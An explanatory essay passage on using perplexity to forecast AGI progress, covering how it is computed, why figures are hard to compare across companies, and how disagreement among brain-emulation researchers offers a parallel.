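For three pieces with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely pieces.

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. But Kaplan, who led a 2020 paper on scaling laws that used the logarithm of perplexity, objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and gets rewards for success. This training can make a model much better at programming or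 research without improving its text prediction, so a company could stay within a limit on perplexity while its models became far more capable.

Perplexity figures are also hard to compare between companies, partly because models divide text into pieces of different lengths. If two models predict a passage equally well overall, but the first divides it into 250 pieces and the second into 200, a perplexity of 8 for the first corresponds to about 13.5 for the second. To make their figures comparable, laboratories would have to use the same passages, kept out of everyone's training data, and calculate the result per character.

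If AI companies disclosed their models' perplexity, forecasters would have comparable data on progress at rival companies, which they now lack. They would still have to decide what level of perplexity corresponds to AGI, just as they do with computing power and time horizons.

### A field with few secrets

Brain emulation research is much less secret than AGI research. Most of it takes place in universities and non-profit institutes, which publish their brain maps and recordings, including the wiring diagrams of the worm and the fruit fly. Yet neuroscientists' estimates of the chance of decoding memories from a preserved brain clustered near 10% and near 75%, and specialists still disagree about how much detail an emulation needs.

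Public data hasn't produced agreement about brain emulation because it doesn't answer the main questions, such as whether a brain map is enough to recover memories. AI companies may hold more informative results, so openness might help AGI forecasting more than it has helped brain emulation forecasting. But even if the companies published everything, researchers might not agree right away.

The neuroscientists also fail Aumann's common knowledge condition, although they have few secrets. They tended to assume their colleagues agreed with them, so many didn't know the field was divided. Researchers could test how much this matters by showing the same 312 people the results and asking them again. If their estimates move closer together, some of the disagreement came from not knowing what others thought. If the two clusters stay where they are, the neuroscientists must have different priors,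 draw different conclusions from the same experiments, or give little weight to each other's judgement.
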